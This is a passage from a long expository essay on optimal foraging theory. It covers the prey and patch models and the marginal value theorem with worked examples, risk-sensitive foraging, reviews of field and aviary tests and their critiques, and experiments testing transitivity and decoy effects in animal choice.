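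The model's three main predictions follow from one piece of algebra. Let $A$ and $B$ be the energy gained and the time spent per second of searching when the forager eats only type 1. If it also eats some of type 2, its rate becomes

$$R = \frac{A + \lambda_2 p_2 e_2}{B + \lambda_2 p_2 h_2}.$$

This is a weighted average of $A/B$, the rate without type 2, and $e_2/h_2$, the profitability of type 2. Raising $p_2$ moves the average closer to $e_2/h_2$, which increases the forager's rate if $e_2/h_2$ is higher than $A/B$ and reduces it if $e_2/h_2$ is lower. To maximize its rate, the forager should therefore take either every item of a type that it encounters or none.

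The abundance of type 2, $\lambda_2$, also affects only the weights, so it can't change whether type 2 is worth eating. If type 2 became ten times as common in the first example, a forager that ate it would gain about 2.1 units per second, even further below the 2.5 it gets by specializing.

With more than two types of food, the forager should rank them by profitability and add them to its diet in that order, until the next type is less profitable than the rate it already gets. Its diet should therefore narrow when good food is abundant and broaden when it is scarce, as MacArthur and Pianka had predicted.

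These results depend on the constraints as much as on the currency. Suppose items come in pairs, and the forager can take only one of each pair. One yields 10 units in 2 seconds and the other 12 units in 6 seconds. The first yields more than twice as much per second, but if finding a pair takes more than 18 seconds on average, the forager does better by taking the second, because it would gain fewer than 2 units on average by spending the extra 4 seconds foraging elsewhere. Stephens (2008) argues that real foragers usually decide whether to take a single item or move on to later opportunities, and that experiments offering two mutually exclusive options model these decisions badly.

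The prediction of all-or-nothing acceptance also holds only if the animal's choices never vary, as Stephens showed in 1985. Real animals regularly eat some of the items they would ignore if the prediction were right.

### When to leave a patch

Eric Charnov developed the patch model in 1973 and published it in 1976 as the marginal value theorem. Let $g(t)$ be the energy a forager has gained after $t$ seconds in a patch, and let $T$ be the travel time between patches. If all patches are alike, its overall rate is

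$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}.$$

An extra second in the patch raises this average if it brings in more than the average, and lowers it if it brings in less. Setting the derivative of $R(t)$ to zero gives the same result:

$$g'(t) = \frac{g(t)}{T+t}.$$

The forager should leave when its current rate of gain has fallen to its average rate, with travel time included.

Suppose $g(t) = 100t/(t+10)$. The patch holds 100 units, and the forager gets half of them in the first 10 seconds. Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, list this as one of two standard forms for the gain function. Its slope is $1000/(t+10)^2$, so the condition becomes

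$$\frac{1000}{(t+10)^2} = \frac{100t}{(t+10)(T+t)},$$

which simplifies to $t^2 = 10T$. The best stay is therefore $\sqrt{10T}$. It is 10 seconds when the trip takes 10 seconds, and 20 seconds when the trip takes 40. In the first case the forager collects 50 units every 20 seconds, or 2.5 per second, and its rate of gain at the moment it leaves is also 2.5.

Calcagno and colleagues prove that the best stay gets longer with travel time for any suitable gain function, even when travel uses energy. They also show that the effect of better patches depends on how they are better. Doubling the food in every patch would double the intake rate but leave the best stay unchanged, because the 100 doesn't appear in $\sqrt{10T}$. If each patch instead yielded the same 100 units twice as fast, the best stay for a 10-second trip would fall to about 7 seconds. Pyke and the textbook chapter *Optimal Foraging*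 both state as a general prediction that foragers should stay for less time where patches are better, which is true in the second example but not the first.

When patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its rate of gain falls to the same level. Suppose half the patches are like the one above, half have four times as much food, and every trip between patches takes 50 seconds. The best policy is to spend 10 seconds in a poor patch and 30 in a rich one. One patch of each kind then yields 350 units in 140 seconds, including travel, for an average of 2.5 units per second. The forager leaves both kinds of patch when its rate of gain drops to that average.

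The best leaving times depend on the average rate, which in turn depends on the leaving times. Researchers can get around this circularity by computer. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, a 2026 paper that still uses the theorem as its benchmark, sets a value for the average rate, calculates the leaving times it implies, and simulates a forager that follows them.

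An animal can satisfy the theorem's condition without measuring any rates. Stephens warns that the condition isn't itself a leaving rule. In a habitat of identical patches, a bird that always left after 10 seconds would satisfy it, and so would one that always left after 50 units. *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2018) describes a more flexible mechanism, in which a decision variable drifts toward a threshold and the animal leaves when the variable reaches it. With the right drift and threshold, and no noise, the animal leaves at exactly the optimal time given by the theorem. In simulations, the mechanism stayed close to optimal across a wide range of environments.

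The theorem also assumes that the forager knows how good each patch is. A forager that doesn't know has a second reason to leave, because a run of bad luck may mean the patch is poor. *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) finds that in environments with two kinds of patch, the best leaving times for such a forager differ from the theorem's. A bird that doesn't leave when the marginal value theorem predicts may therefore still be maximizing its intake, but with less information than the theorem assumes.

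### Missing the optimum costs little

The table shows what the forager earns, in units per second, if it stays for various times in the patch with 100 units.

| Stay | 10-second trip | 40-second trip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 10 seconds | **2.50** | 1.00 |
| 14 seconds | 2.43 | 1.08 |
| 15 seconds | 2.40 | 1.09 |
| 20 seconds | 2.22 | **1.11** |
| 40 seconds | 1.60 | 1.00 |

With a 10-second trip, staying 15 seconds instead of 10 is a 50% error, but it reduces intake by only 4%. Any stay between about 7 and 15 seconds does at least that well. Biologists call an optimum like this *flat*. Other smooth gain functions also produce flat optima, because the slope of any smooth curve is zero at its peak, although the width of the flat part varies.

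The 14-second row matters most for what competence implies. A bird that always stayed 14 seconds, regardless of travel time, would get 97% of the maximum food intake in both habitats. The theorem predicts that a maximizer will double its stay when the trip gets four times as long, but it would get only about 3% more food than the bird that never adjusts. An observer who measured only how much the two birds ate would have trouble telling them apart.

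Three percent might still matter to a bird that barely survives the winter, and natural selection has had a long time to act on small differences. But *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) argues that biologists shouldn't reject a model because an animal departed from the predicted behavior unless they also work out how much fitness the animal lost by doing so. This is fair, but it makes the models harder to refute. If a 50% error in staying time is acceptable, behavior produced by many rules that don't maximize anything will also count as consistent with the models.

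### Gambling to survive the night

A forager that maximizes its average intake should be indifferent to risk. It would have no preference between an option that brings 10 joules a minute, give or take 10, and one that brings 10 joules a minute, give or take 1,000, because the averages are equal. Stephens considers this a failure of the classic models, since a real forager would hardly be indifferent.

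The energy-budget rule, which came out of work by Thomas Caraco and Stephens around 1980, replaces the currency. It applies to a small bird in winter that must have enough energy stored at dusk to live until morning. Suppose the bird's energy gain over the day follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and it needs $K$ units to survive. Its chance of falling short is

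$$P(\text{shortfall}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{K-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The bird wants the fraction in brackets to be as low as possible. If it needs more than it can expect to get, the fraction is positive, and a larger $\sigma$ brings it down toward zero. If it needs less, the fraction is negative, and a smaller $\sigma$ pushes it further down.

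Suppose the bird can choose between two food sources that each yield 10 units on average, a steady one with a standard deviation of 1 and an erratic one with a standard deviation of 4. If it needs 12 units to survive, its chance of surviving is 2% with the steady source and 31% with the erratic one, so it should choose the erratic one. If it needs 8, the chances are 98% and 69%, so it should choose the steady one.

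This is expected-utility maximization with survival as the outcome that matters. Give the bird a utility of 1 if it has at least $K$ units at dusk and 0 if it has less. The expected utility of each food source is then

$$EU = 1 \times P(\text{survive}) + 0 \times P(\text{starve}) = P(\text{survive}).$$

The bird chooses the erratic source on a cold day and the steady source on a mild one because a cold night raises the amount of food it needs to live. Its utility function over living and dying stays the same. An observer who assumed that the bird valued energy for its own sake might wrongly conclude that its attitude to risk was unstable.

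The rule gives the direction of the preference, but Lim and colleagues point out that the strength of the preference should vary too. Suppose the bird can take 10 units for certain or gamble on the erratic source. If it needs 9 units, gambling lowers its chance of survival from 100% to 60%. If it needs only 2, gambling lowers it to 98%, so natural selection against gambling would be weak. Lim and colleagues use this difference to defend the rule against experiments on risk that seem to contradict it.

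They also discuss a model with a second threshold, for breeding. Suppose the bird needs 4 units to survive the night and 11 to breed, and survival and breeding count equally. Choosing the erratic source over the steady one lowers its chance of survival by about 7 percentage points but raises its chance of breeding by 24. It should therefore choose the erratic source, whereas the survival rule alone predicts the steady one, because the bird expects to get far more than it needs to survive.

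### What a fixed currency rules out

Suppose a bird in the worked example, with a 10-second trip, always stays 25 seconds in a patch. Its choices may satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, in which case some utility function fits them. But the patch model assumes that the bird maximizes energy per second, and from the measured gain curve and travel time it predicts a stay of 10 seconds. The bird's longer stay contradicts that prediction and gives up 18% of its possible intake.

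That makes a foraging model a stricter test than a representation theorem. Agents violate the theorem's conditions only when their choices are inconsistent, but even consistent agents can contradict the model's predictions.

It is hard to tell which part of the model failed. The bird might be maximizing a different currency, it might not know how long the next trip will take, or it might be watching for hawks. Biologists usually respond by changing one of the assumptions. For example, when great tits stayed longer than a model based on gross energy predicted, a model that subtracted the energy spent on traveling and searching was much more accurate.

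Such a repair is fine if the new assumption has consequences of its own. An experimenter can separately measure the energy birds use in flying, then increase it and see whether they stay even longer. Similarly, if a biologist measures the breeding threshold beforehand, it makes the model's prediction definite. But if the biologist adds the threshold only after seeing a well-fed bird gamble, and picks whatever value fits, the model becomes another way of finding a utility function after the fact.

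The exact numbers matter because broad trends don't distinguish well between explanations. Stephens accepts an argument by the biologist John McNamara that *any* rate-maximizing model would predict longer stays after longer trips. He also concedes that many models would predict the same trends merely by favoring more food in less time. An animal following a rule of thumb such as "stay longer when the trip was tiring" would also stay longer after longer trips.

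Each of these models also covers only one kind of decision. To test whether an animal maximizes a single utility function across several kinds, a biologist needs a currency that includes everything at stake in them. Some researchers have moved toward this by including the risk of being eaten as well as food.

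## What field and aviary tests of foraging models found

Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov wrote in their 1977 review, *Optimal Foraging*, that the available data supported the simple models "reasonably well". By 1986 there was much more data, and David Stephens and John Krebs reviewed 125 studies for a book on the subject. Stephens reports that the animals' behavior unambiguously matched a model's numerical predictions in only 11 of them.

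The count of 11 matches understates how well the models did, because about 64% of the studies weren't designed to test numerical predictions. About 45 were, and if all 11 matches came from those, the models got the numbers right about a quarter of the time. But Stephens and Krebs took every author's conclusions at face value, and other biologists have criticized some of the 11.

### Two trends that hold almost everywhere

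The models predict the direction of a change much better than its size. In almost every case biologists have studied, animals stay longer in a patch when the next one takes longer to reach. Stephens thought in 1990 that this might be the most general finding from two decades of modeling in behavioral ecology. He knew of only two exceptions, one in which travel time had no effect and one in which it had an effect when the model predicted none. The pigeons in the 2026 study, which were slower to leave high platforms, also fit the trend.

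Animals also prefer food that yields more energy per second of handling. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour* describes an experiment in which Elner and Hughes fed mussels to shore crabs. A big mussel holds more meat but takes longer to open, so an intermediate size yields the most energy per second. When mussels were unlimited, the crabs chose sizes close to the predicted best one. As mussels of those sizes ran out, the crabs took somewhat larger or smaller ones.

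Russell Gray, one of the theory's harshest critics, found that over 75% of the relevant studies supported this preference, but he dismissed the prediction as trivially obvious. Thomas Schoener, who had written one of the first reviews of the field, replied that it wasn't obvious to ecologists before the theory existed, when they mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

Schoener's reply seems right, but as the last section explained, neither trend is good evidence that animals maximize their long-run rate of intake. Stephens once argued for strict rate maximization but later gave it up, partly because animals care about risk, and partly because in some laboratory experiments they prefer a small reward soon to a larger one later, even though the next choice comes at the same time either way. An animal that does this consistently ends up with less food. Stephens's revised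 claim is that foragers behave economically, in the loose sense that they tend to choose options that bring more food in less time.

### Staying too long

When animals deviate from the patch model's predictions, they usually stay in a patch too long. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies that compared how long animals stayed with how long the theorem predicts. The animals deviated from the prediction in 23 of them. Staying too long was the more common error in 19 of those studies, leaving too early was more common in two, and both errors were about equally common in the remaining two. In another seven studies, the animals' behavior was inconsistent with the theorem, but the direction of the error was unclear. Those seven include the experiment in which starlings responded to random variation in their last trip.

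If errors in either direction were equally likely, the probability that at least 19 of 21 studies lean toward overstaying would be about 1 in 9,000. The studies aren't fully independent, because several used the same species or came from the same laboratory, but luck still isn't a plausible explanation.

The errors vary widely in size. Bluegill sunfish that had to swim through four equally stocked patches in a pond stayed between 4% and 157% longer, on average, than the theorem predicts. Great tits in an aviary, where the experimenter varied the trip between patches, sometimes left too early but more often too late. Wild starlings collecting mealworms from a feeder that gradually slowed down also stayed too long more often than not. The model that fit their behavior best assumed they maximized the energy available for their chicks' growth.

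Results from three studies matched the theorem. In a later starling experiment, 11 of 12 birds stayed as long as predicted, and hummingbirds at artificial flowers came close to the prediction. Bumblebees on foxgloves visited about as many flowers as predicted, but this match was easy to get because the prediction was a range and individual bees varied widely.

Imprecise timing could account for some of the overstaying. In the earlier worked example, where the best stay is 10 seconds, leaving 5 seconds early reduces the bird's intake by 11%, while leaving 5 seconds late reduces it by only 4%. Suppose each stay comes out either 5 seconds shorter or 5 seconds longer than the bird intended. It will get the most food by aiming for about 12 seconds. This bird is maximizing its intake as well as it can, but an observer would find that its average stay was 20% too long. Imprecise timing can't explain,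 however, why some sunfish stayed more than twice as long as they should have.

Alan Kamil and colleagues tested blue jays with patches that held either one food item or none, and found that the jays searched the empty ones for too long. The jays searched even longer when they had been fed beforehand. Nonacs takes this as a sign that they weren't underestimating how much food they could find elsewhere, which might have explained the long searches.

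The tests may also be at fault. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, examined how well studies of birds satisfied the assumptions of the patch models and found that nearly every assumption failed in at least some studies. Nonacs didn't check the assumptions or calculations in the studies he reviewed, so some of the 23 deviations, and some of the three matches, may come from using a model that didn't apply.

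### Great tits on a conveyor belt

The prey model's best-known failure is its prediction that a forager will take either every item of a type or none. In Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues' *Optimal prey selection in the Great Tit* (1977), the birds picked pieces of mealworm off a moving belt. When both profitable and unprofitable pieces were rare, the birds took them without discriminating. When profitable pieces became common, the birds selectively ignored the unprofitable ones, however common those were. The model correctly predicted this, including the surprising result that the abundance of unprofitable pieces made no difference. But the birds became choosy gradually, not in the single jump the model predicts.

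Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the test with the two types in random order, so that the birds couldn't predict the next item as they could in some earlier experiments. The table compares the results with the model's predictions below and above the critical rate, the rate at which good items become common enough that the birds should specialize.

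| | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Good type | Always take it | Birds took it in 95% of cases |
| Poor type, below the critical rate | Always take it | No detectable difference from "always" in 77% of cases |
| Poor type, above the critical rate | Never take it | Detectable difference from "always" in 67% of cases |

The last row applies a lenient test of the model, because a bird could eat many poor items and still differ detectably from "always". The birds usually became choosier when the model predicted they would, but none ever stopped eating the poor type completely, so they were never as choosy as predicted.

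The mistake may have made little difference to their intake. In the last section's example of a forager that should specialize, eating half of the poor items it meets would reduce its intake by only 4%.

Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds kept sampling the poor food to find out whether it was still poor, which would be sensible in a changing world. But the birds might also have accepted some poor food because they confused the two types, had a run of bad luck with the good ones, or varied in their behavior. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

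The model also predicts that the abundance of a poor food doesn't affect whether it is worth eating. Tests of this prediction have given mixed results, though Stephens thinks it does fairly well if the better studies are given more weight.

### Prey that run away

In 2001 Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed studies of animals' diets and found that the prey model predicted diets less well when the prey could move and so might escape, unlike a mealworm on a belt. *Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* (Hossie, Chan and Murray, 2021) describes the two explanations that Sih and Christensen proposed.

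One is that biologists often measure handling time from the moment of capture and leave out the chase. This can reverse the profitability ranking of two foods. In the last section's example, type 1 prey yields 10 units for 2 seconds of handling and type 2 yields 4 units for the same time. If type 1 also takes 8 seconds to chase down, its profitability falls from 5 units per second to 1, which is half that of type 2. A biologist who timed handling from capture would think a predator that ignored type 1 was choosing badly, even if it was maximizing its intake.

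The other explanation is that a predator's diet may depend more on what it manages to catch than on what it chooses to attack. A predator that eats mostly slow prey may attack fast prey just as readily but miss it more often.

Hossie and colleagues tested dragonfly nymphs with leopard frog tadpoles, which are palatable but hard to catch, and toad tadpoles, which are easier to catch but taste bad. The nymphs killed disproportionately many toad tadpoles when prey were scarce and disproportionately many leopard frog tadpoles when prey were plentiful. The prey model predicts that predators become choosier as food becomes plentiful. But it also predicts that they eat whatever they meet when food is scarce, so it doesn't explain why the worse prey was overrepresented then, though ease of capture would. The nymphs also typically killed about a third of the available toad tadpoles without eating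 them, which is hard to explain as a way of gaining energy.

By the same logic, the model should do well for predators whose prey hardly resist. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* makes this argument about wasps that hunt cicadas, which are "essentially immobile prey" because they mostly rely on camouflage and have little chance of outflying a wasp. In one species of wasp, large individuals caught large cicadas more often than expected, as the model predicts. But a shortage of prey can easily be mistaken for selectivity. In Arizona, wasps of a second species never caught two small kinds of cicada, but few of those cicadas were still alive by the time the wasps were hunting.

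### Is the theory a waste of time?

Experts disagreed about what these results meant. In separate chapters of a 1987 book, Schoener concluded that tests had often verified foraging theory and that biologists should pursue it further, while Gray thought the models had failed badly.

That same year, in *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, Pierce and Ollason (1987) went further and argued that nobody could test whether animals forage optimally. Their reason was that if an animal doesn't maximize one thing, a biologist can always suggest that it was maximizing another. They compared models revised in this way to old models of the solar system, in which astronomers added small circles to the planets' supposed circular orbits around the earth. Those old models predicted the planets' movements very accurately but were wrong.

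Pierce and Ollason's main example is the great tits in the aviary, whose long stays fit the model once Richard Cowie, who ran the experiment, accounted for the energy used in traveling and searching. He concluded that the birds foraged optimally. Pierce and Ollason reply that he should then have measured that energy use experimentally. They also point out that bad data can help a model pass a test that looks for agreement, because a small or noisy sample is less likely to show that a prediction is wrong. The agreement found for bumblebees on foxgloves may be due to such data.

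Their most fundamental objection, which they consider fatal to the theory, is that natural selection favors animals that leave more offspring over their whole lives, and an animal's life doesn't divide neatly into independent activities. If a bird has to watch for hawks while it eats, there is no reason to expect it to eat as fast as possible.

The objection shows only that energy is sometimes the wrong currency, but that matters for the larger question of what competence implies. An animal that maximized its total number of offspring would usually fall short of the maximum in each activity, because the activities compete for its time. So a bird that fails to maximize its energy intake may still be maximizing something broader, and success in maximizing energy intake is hardly evidence that a bird does so.

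Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel replied in the same issue of the journal. They agreed that foraging studies had some of these problems, but thought most of the attack rested on a misreading of the logic of optimization. They argued that "fitness" has a definite technical meaning in any specific model, even if it may sound circular in general discussion.

Pyke defends revising the models as standard scientific practice. When a prediction fails, biologists revise the assumptions and test the new predictions. Pyke reports that predictions and observations have generally agreed much better after reasonable revisions. But almost any model fits better with an extra term, so his defense depends on the tests of the new predictions.

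### Adding hunger and predators

Nonacs proposed the most ambitious revision. He suspected that animals stay too long because they must avoid starvation and predators as well as gather food, so he simulated foragers that faced both dangers.

Each simulated patch has 20 hiding places and starts with 4, 8 or 12 prey. At each time step, the forager searches one hiding place at random, uses 1 unit of energy and gains 5 if it finds prey. It can store up to 50 units and dies if it runs out. A predator may also be waiting in the patch. The risk of death is 10% in the first step and falls with each safe step, because a patch that has been safe for a while probably has no predator. Moving to another patch uses an extra unit of energy and carries a 5% risk of death.

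Nonacs worked backward from the last of 250 time steps. For every combination of energy reserves, remaining prey and current danger, he calculated whether the forager would do better staying or leaving. He then simulated 20,000 foragers that used the resulting policy and compared them with foragers that followed the marginal value theorem.

The first group stayed longer because moving was riskier than staying. A forager that moves has a 5% chance of dying on the way and a 10% chance of dying in its first step after arriving, or about 14.5% in total. If it has already spent ten safe steps where it is, one more carries a risk of only about 1.4%, so even a nearly empty patch can be worth staying in.

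The table shows how well foragers that followed the theorem did, as a percentage of what the others achieved. Nonacs ran the simulation with three goals: surviving as long as possible, collecting food for young, and finding mates.

| Conditions | Survival | Feeding young | Finding mates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21% | 78% | 45% |
| All risks ten times lower | 75% | 79% | 97% |
| Constant risk within patches | 78% | 96% | 84% |
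| Close to the theorem's assumptions | 98% | 99% | 91% |

The theorem works well when its assumptions hold, but can do very badly when an animal can make itself safer by staying put. The baseline risks are extreme, since few real birds face a one-in-seven chance of death each time they move between bushes. But even with risks ten times lower, animals that followed the theorem survived only 75% as well.

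The simulation shows that a sensible animal could overstay for these reasons, but not that the animals in the 26 studies did. Many of them were in cages, tanks or aviaries, where nothing was hunting them. The explanation applies to those animals only if they had learned caution in the wild or inherited it.

### Discovery or rescue

A repair like this does more than rescue a model if its new assumptions make testable predictions, and Nonacs's do. When moving between patches gets harder, the theorem predicts that foragers will take more food from every patch before leaving, but in his survival and mating scenarios they take slightly less from the richest patches. His model also suggests that desert rodents should respond differently to different predators. A rodent avoiding rattlesnakes, which wait in ambush, should stay longer in each patch, while one avoiding owls, which move around, should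 spend more time in its refuge.

The blue jays' behavior gives Nonacs's model a little support. In the model, foragers tend to exhaust patches more thoroughly when their energy reserves are high, because they can then put safety first. The jays likewise searched empty patches for longer after a meal. If they had overstayed out of desperation, they would presumably have searched longer when hungry. Nonacs already knew this result when he wrote the paper, so it supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

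Bernard Roitberg's work on fruit flies followed a better order, with the prediction made before the observations. Female flies search trees for fruit to lay their eggs on, and Roitberg's model took account of tree quality, the time of day and how many eggs a fly was carrying. He compared optimistic flies, which overestimated how quickly they would find another tree, with pessimistic flies, which underestimated it. Both did nearly as well as the optimum if their errors were small or moderate, but with large errors the pessimists did worse. Roitberg therefore predicted that optimistic flies would be more common in nature, and observations confirmed it. This is a success for an optimality model, although the behavior it predicted was a biased rule of thumb.

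Researchers can also measure the new currency separately, as Nonacs and Dill (1993) did with ants in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?* They first fed colonies liquid diets of five strengths, the weakest 16 times more dilute than the strongest, and measured how much the colonies grew on each. Then they let colonies choose between a patch with richer food, where foraging ants might die, and a safe patch with poorer food.

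The difference in calories between the patches didn't significantly predict how much the ants used the risky one. The difference in expected growth predicted it well, accounting for about 82% of the variation. The ants used both patches equally when the extra growth from the better food roughly made up for the workers the colony lost. These results fit neither a model in which colonies maximize energy nor one in which they minimize deaths. The growth figures came from a separate experiment, so the experimenters couldn't have adjusted them to fit the ants' choices.

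Nonacs and Dill were responding to David Ward, a biologist who had suggested that animals *satisfice*, or settle for whatever is good enough. Ward cited their own ants, because colonies on half-strength food grew about as well as colonies on full-strength food and so had little reason to be picky. But when both patches were safe, the colonies always preferred the stronger food. Ward also cited a study by Mark Ritchie in which only 63% of ground squirrels had the optimal diet. Nonacs and Dill pointed out that the other 37% had fewer offspring, as foraging theory would predict. This is also one of the few cases where someone checked whether animals that missed the optimum did worse.

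Their more general reply to Ward is less satisfying. They argue that if an animal has less than a second to decide, a quick and largely effective rule of thumb is optimal, so an animal that uses one is still optimizing under a constraint. This may be a useful way to study what behavior is for, but with suitable constraints almost any decent heuristic counts as optimal, and the word no longer distinguishes a maximizer from a heuristic system. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to put the animal in a situation its rules don't fit.

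Green raises a related problem in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*. A model can identify the best strategy only among those its author thought of. Thomas Caraco and a colleague had modeled web-building spiders as either staying at one site or moving, regardless of how well they were doing. Green showed that a spider would catch far more prey if it stayed after catching something and left after catching nothing. A real spider that followed this rule would have contradicted the model while outperforming both of its options.

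If all we know about an animal is that it feeds itself well, we can predict with some confidence that it will stay longer in a patch when trips get longer, and that it will become choosier when good food is plentiful, at least if its prey can't flee. But we would often be wrong about how long it stays or how choosy it becomes, and a good estimate might require separate measurements of the dangers it faces and the food's value to it.

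The ants' choices fit a maximizing model about as well as any described here, but they concern only one trade-off, between food and danger. Nonacs and Dill state that nobody has tested whether an animal is optimal across everything it does. They don't think ecologists should try, because they regard global optimality as part of the definition of a perfectly adapted organism, not as a prediction about real organisms.

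## Experiments that test animals' choices for consistency

A foraging model can fail just because it is wrong about what the animal maximizes. Consistency tests avoid this problem because the experimenter doesn't need to know what the animal values to check whether its choices fit *some* fixed scale of value. If a bird prefers worms to seeds and seeds to berries, but berries to worms, no fixed scale fits its choices.

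To test transitivity, experimenters offer an animal A with B, B with C, and A with C. Animals rarely pick the same option every time, so experimenters repeat each pairing and count an option as preferred if the animal takes it in more than half the trials. If an animal prefers A to B and B to C, *weak* transitivity requires it to take A over C in more than half the trials. *Strong* transitivity requires it to take A over C at least as often as it took A over B, and at least as often as it took B over C. Repetition matters because chance alone often produces cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Three pairings can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a quarter of animals choosing at random would look intransitive.

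To test regularity and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the experimenter offers A and B, then adds an inferior third option, C, called a decoy. Suppose the animal takes A 60% of the time and B 40%. If each option has a fixed value $V$ and the animal chooses options in proportion to their values, then with all three on offer

$$P(A) = \frac{V_A}{V_A+V_B+V_C}, \qquad \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{V_A}{V_B}.$$

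Adding C should not change the ratio of A choices to B choices. If A and B started at 60% and 40%, and C takes 10% of the choices, A should fall to 54% and B to 36%. Biologists call this the constant-ratio rule and use it as a strict version of independence. Regularity is more lenient, since only a share above 60% for A or above 40% for B would violate it.

An animal with fixed values can break the constant-ratio rule. Suppose C looks like B, and the animal sometimes takes C by mistake when it wants B. All of C's 10% then comes from B's share, and the split between A, B and C changes from 60, 40 and 0 to 60, 30 and 10. Mistakes like this can't push A's share above 60%, so violations of regularity are better evidence against a fixed scale of value.

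### Preferences that go in circles

The biologist Sharoni Shafir gave 15 honeybees choices between artificial flowers that differed in depth and in how much sugar water they held. *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) reports that three of the bees preferred flower A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A. The other 12 chose as if they valued each flower on a fixed scale. Bees that compare flowers one attribute at a time could have made the same choices, so we can't infer which method these 12 used.

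An experiment on gray jays in Ontario suggests how comparing attributes can lead to intransitive choices. Twelve free-living jays collected raisins from inside wire-mesh tubes, which presumably felt more dangerous the further in they went. Option A was one raisin 28 cm inside, B was two raisins at 42 cm, and C was three at 56 cm. Each jay made 50 choices in each pairing. All 12 took A more often than B (71% of the time on average) and B more often than C (82%). If their preferences were transitive, they would also have favored A over C, but they took A only 48% of the time. A jay would choose this way if it went to the safer tube unless the other held at least two more raisins.

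The largest test, reported in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019), used *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons. The researchers put 100 to 200 worms at a time in the middle of a dish with attractive smells or salts near the edge, and counted how many ended up at each. They tested 28 options in all 378 pairings. More than 85% of the time, the worms favored whichever option had attracted them more strongly on its own. But they consistently preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

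A group whose members rank options differently can have cyclic preferences even if none of its members do. To check for this, Iwanir and colleagues retested the minority of worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl. Most of them chose diacetyl this time, so they were not a subgroup with a different ranking.

Full cycles were rare, making up only 3% of the 243 trios of different substances that the researchers could classify with confidence. The cycle they studied most closely seems to begin in the worms' senses. Diacetyl in the air weakened the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole or even turned it into repulsion, but trimethylthiazole had no such effect on their attraction to diacetyl. The researchers traced this mainly to one pair of sensory neurons that responds to both smells. Perhaps trimethylthiazole smells different to a worm when diacetyl is around. If so, we could restore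 consistency by counting trimethylthiazole with and without diacetyl as two different options, but then we could no longer predict the worms' choices from how they respond to each smell alone.

### Adding a decoy

The worms also violated regularity with the same three smells. When they could go to isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl or an odorless buffer, about twice as many chose isoamyl alcohol as diacetyl. When trimethylthiazole replaced the buffer, about twice as many chose diacetyl as isoamyl alcohol. Only about 10% went to the trimethylthiazole, but its presence raised diacetyl's share to more than half.

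The best-known decoy experiment on birds gave a less clear result. In *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour*, Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta on artificial flowers. Each bird chose between two kinds of flower in one treatment and among three in the other, and half the birds had the two-flower treatment first.

| Flower | Nectar | Sugar | Energy (joules per second) | Share of choices, two kinds | Share of choices, three kinds |
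|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 15 µl | 40% | 81.9 | 41% | 28% |
| Full | 45 µl | 30% | 92.0 | 59% | 54% |
| Decoy | 10 µl | 35% | 59.5 | – | 17% |

The sweet flower was better than the decoy in both respects, while the full flower was better only in volume. In people, such a decoy tends to help the option that is better in both respects, so the researchers expected the birds to choose the sweet flower more often when the decoy was present, but they chose it less often. Under the constant-ratio rule, the full flower's share should have fallen to 49% and the sweet flower's to 34%. The birds' actual choices differed significantly from these figures (p = 0.039).

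The birds as a group didn't violate regularity, since neither flower's share rose when the decoy was added. Seven birds did, but the increases were only one to nine choices per hundred, and none is large enough by itself to rule out chance. Bateson and colleagues suggest that the birds may have paid attention mainly to volume, so the decoy took choices from the sweet flower because their volumes were close. A bird with fixed values that sometimes confused those two flowers would behave in much the same way.

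In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (Shafir, Waite and Smith, 2002), experimenters added a relatively unattractive third option, and honeybees and jays shifted toward whichever original option was more similar to it, which confusion can't explain. The jays even chose the more similar option more often in absolute terms, which violates regularity.

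Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman of the University of Sydney tested the slime mold *Physarum polycephalum*, a single giant cell with no brain. They offered it foods that differed in quality and in exposure to light, which it avoids. Its preferences between pairs of foods were transitive. But when they added a decoy, a third food that it liked even less, starved slime molds chose their favorite much more than before, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* reports that in some situations, ant colonies choosing a new nest respect independence of irrelevant alternatives, so a decoy doesn't have this effect on them.

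### Was the animal just hungrier?

An experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by trying them. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that a decoy can therefore change how much an animal has eaten before the test. If the animal then chooses differently, the reason may just be that it is more or less hungry.

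In the experiment, starlings pecked colored keys for food. Two keys were the main options and two were decoys. After each meal, a minute passed before the next trial.

| Key | Food | Wait | Food per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 units | 10 seconds | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 units | 4 seconds | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 units | 20 seconds | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 unit | 4 seconds | 0.9 |

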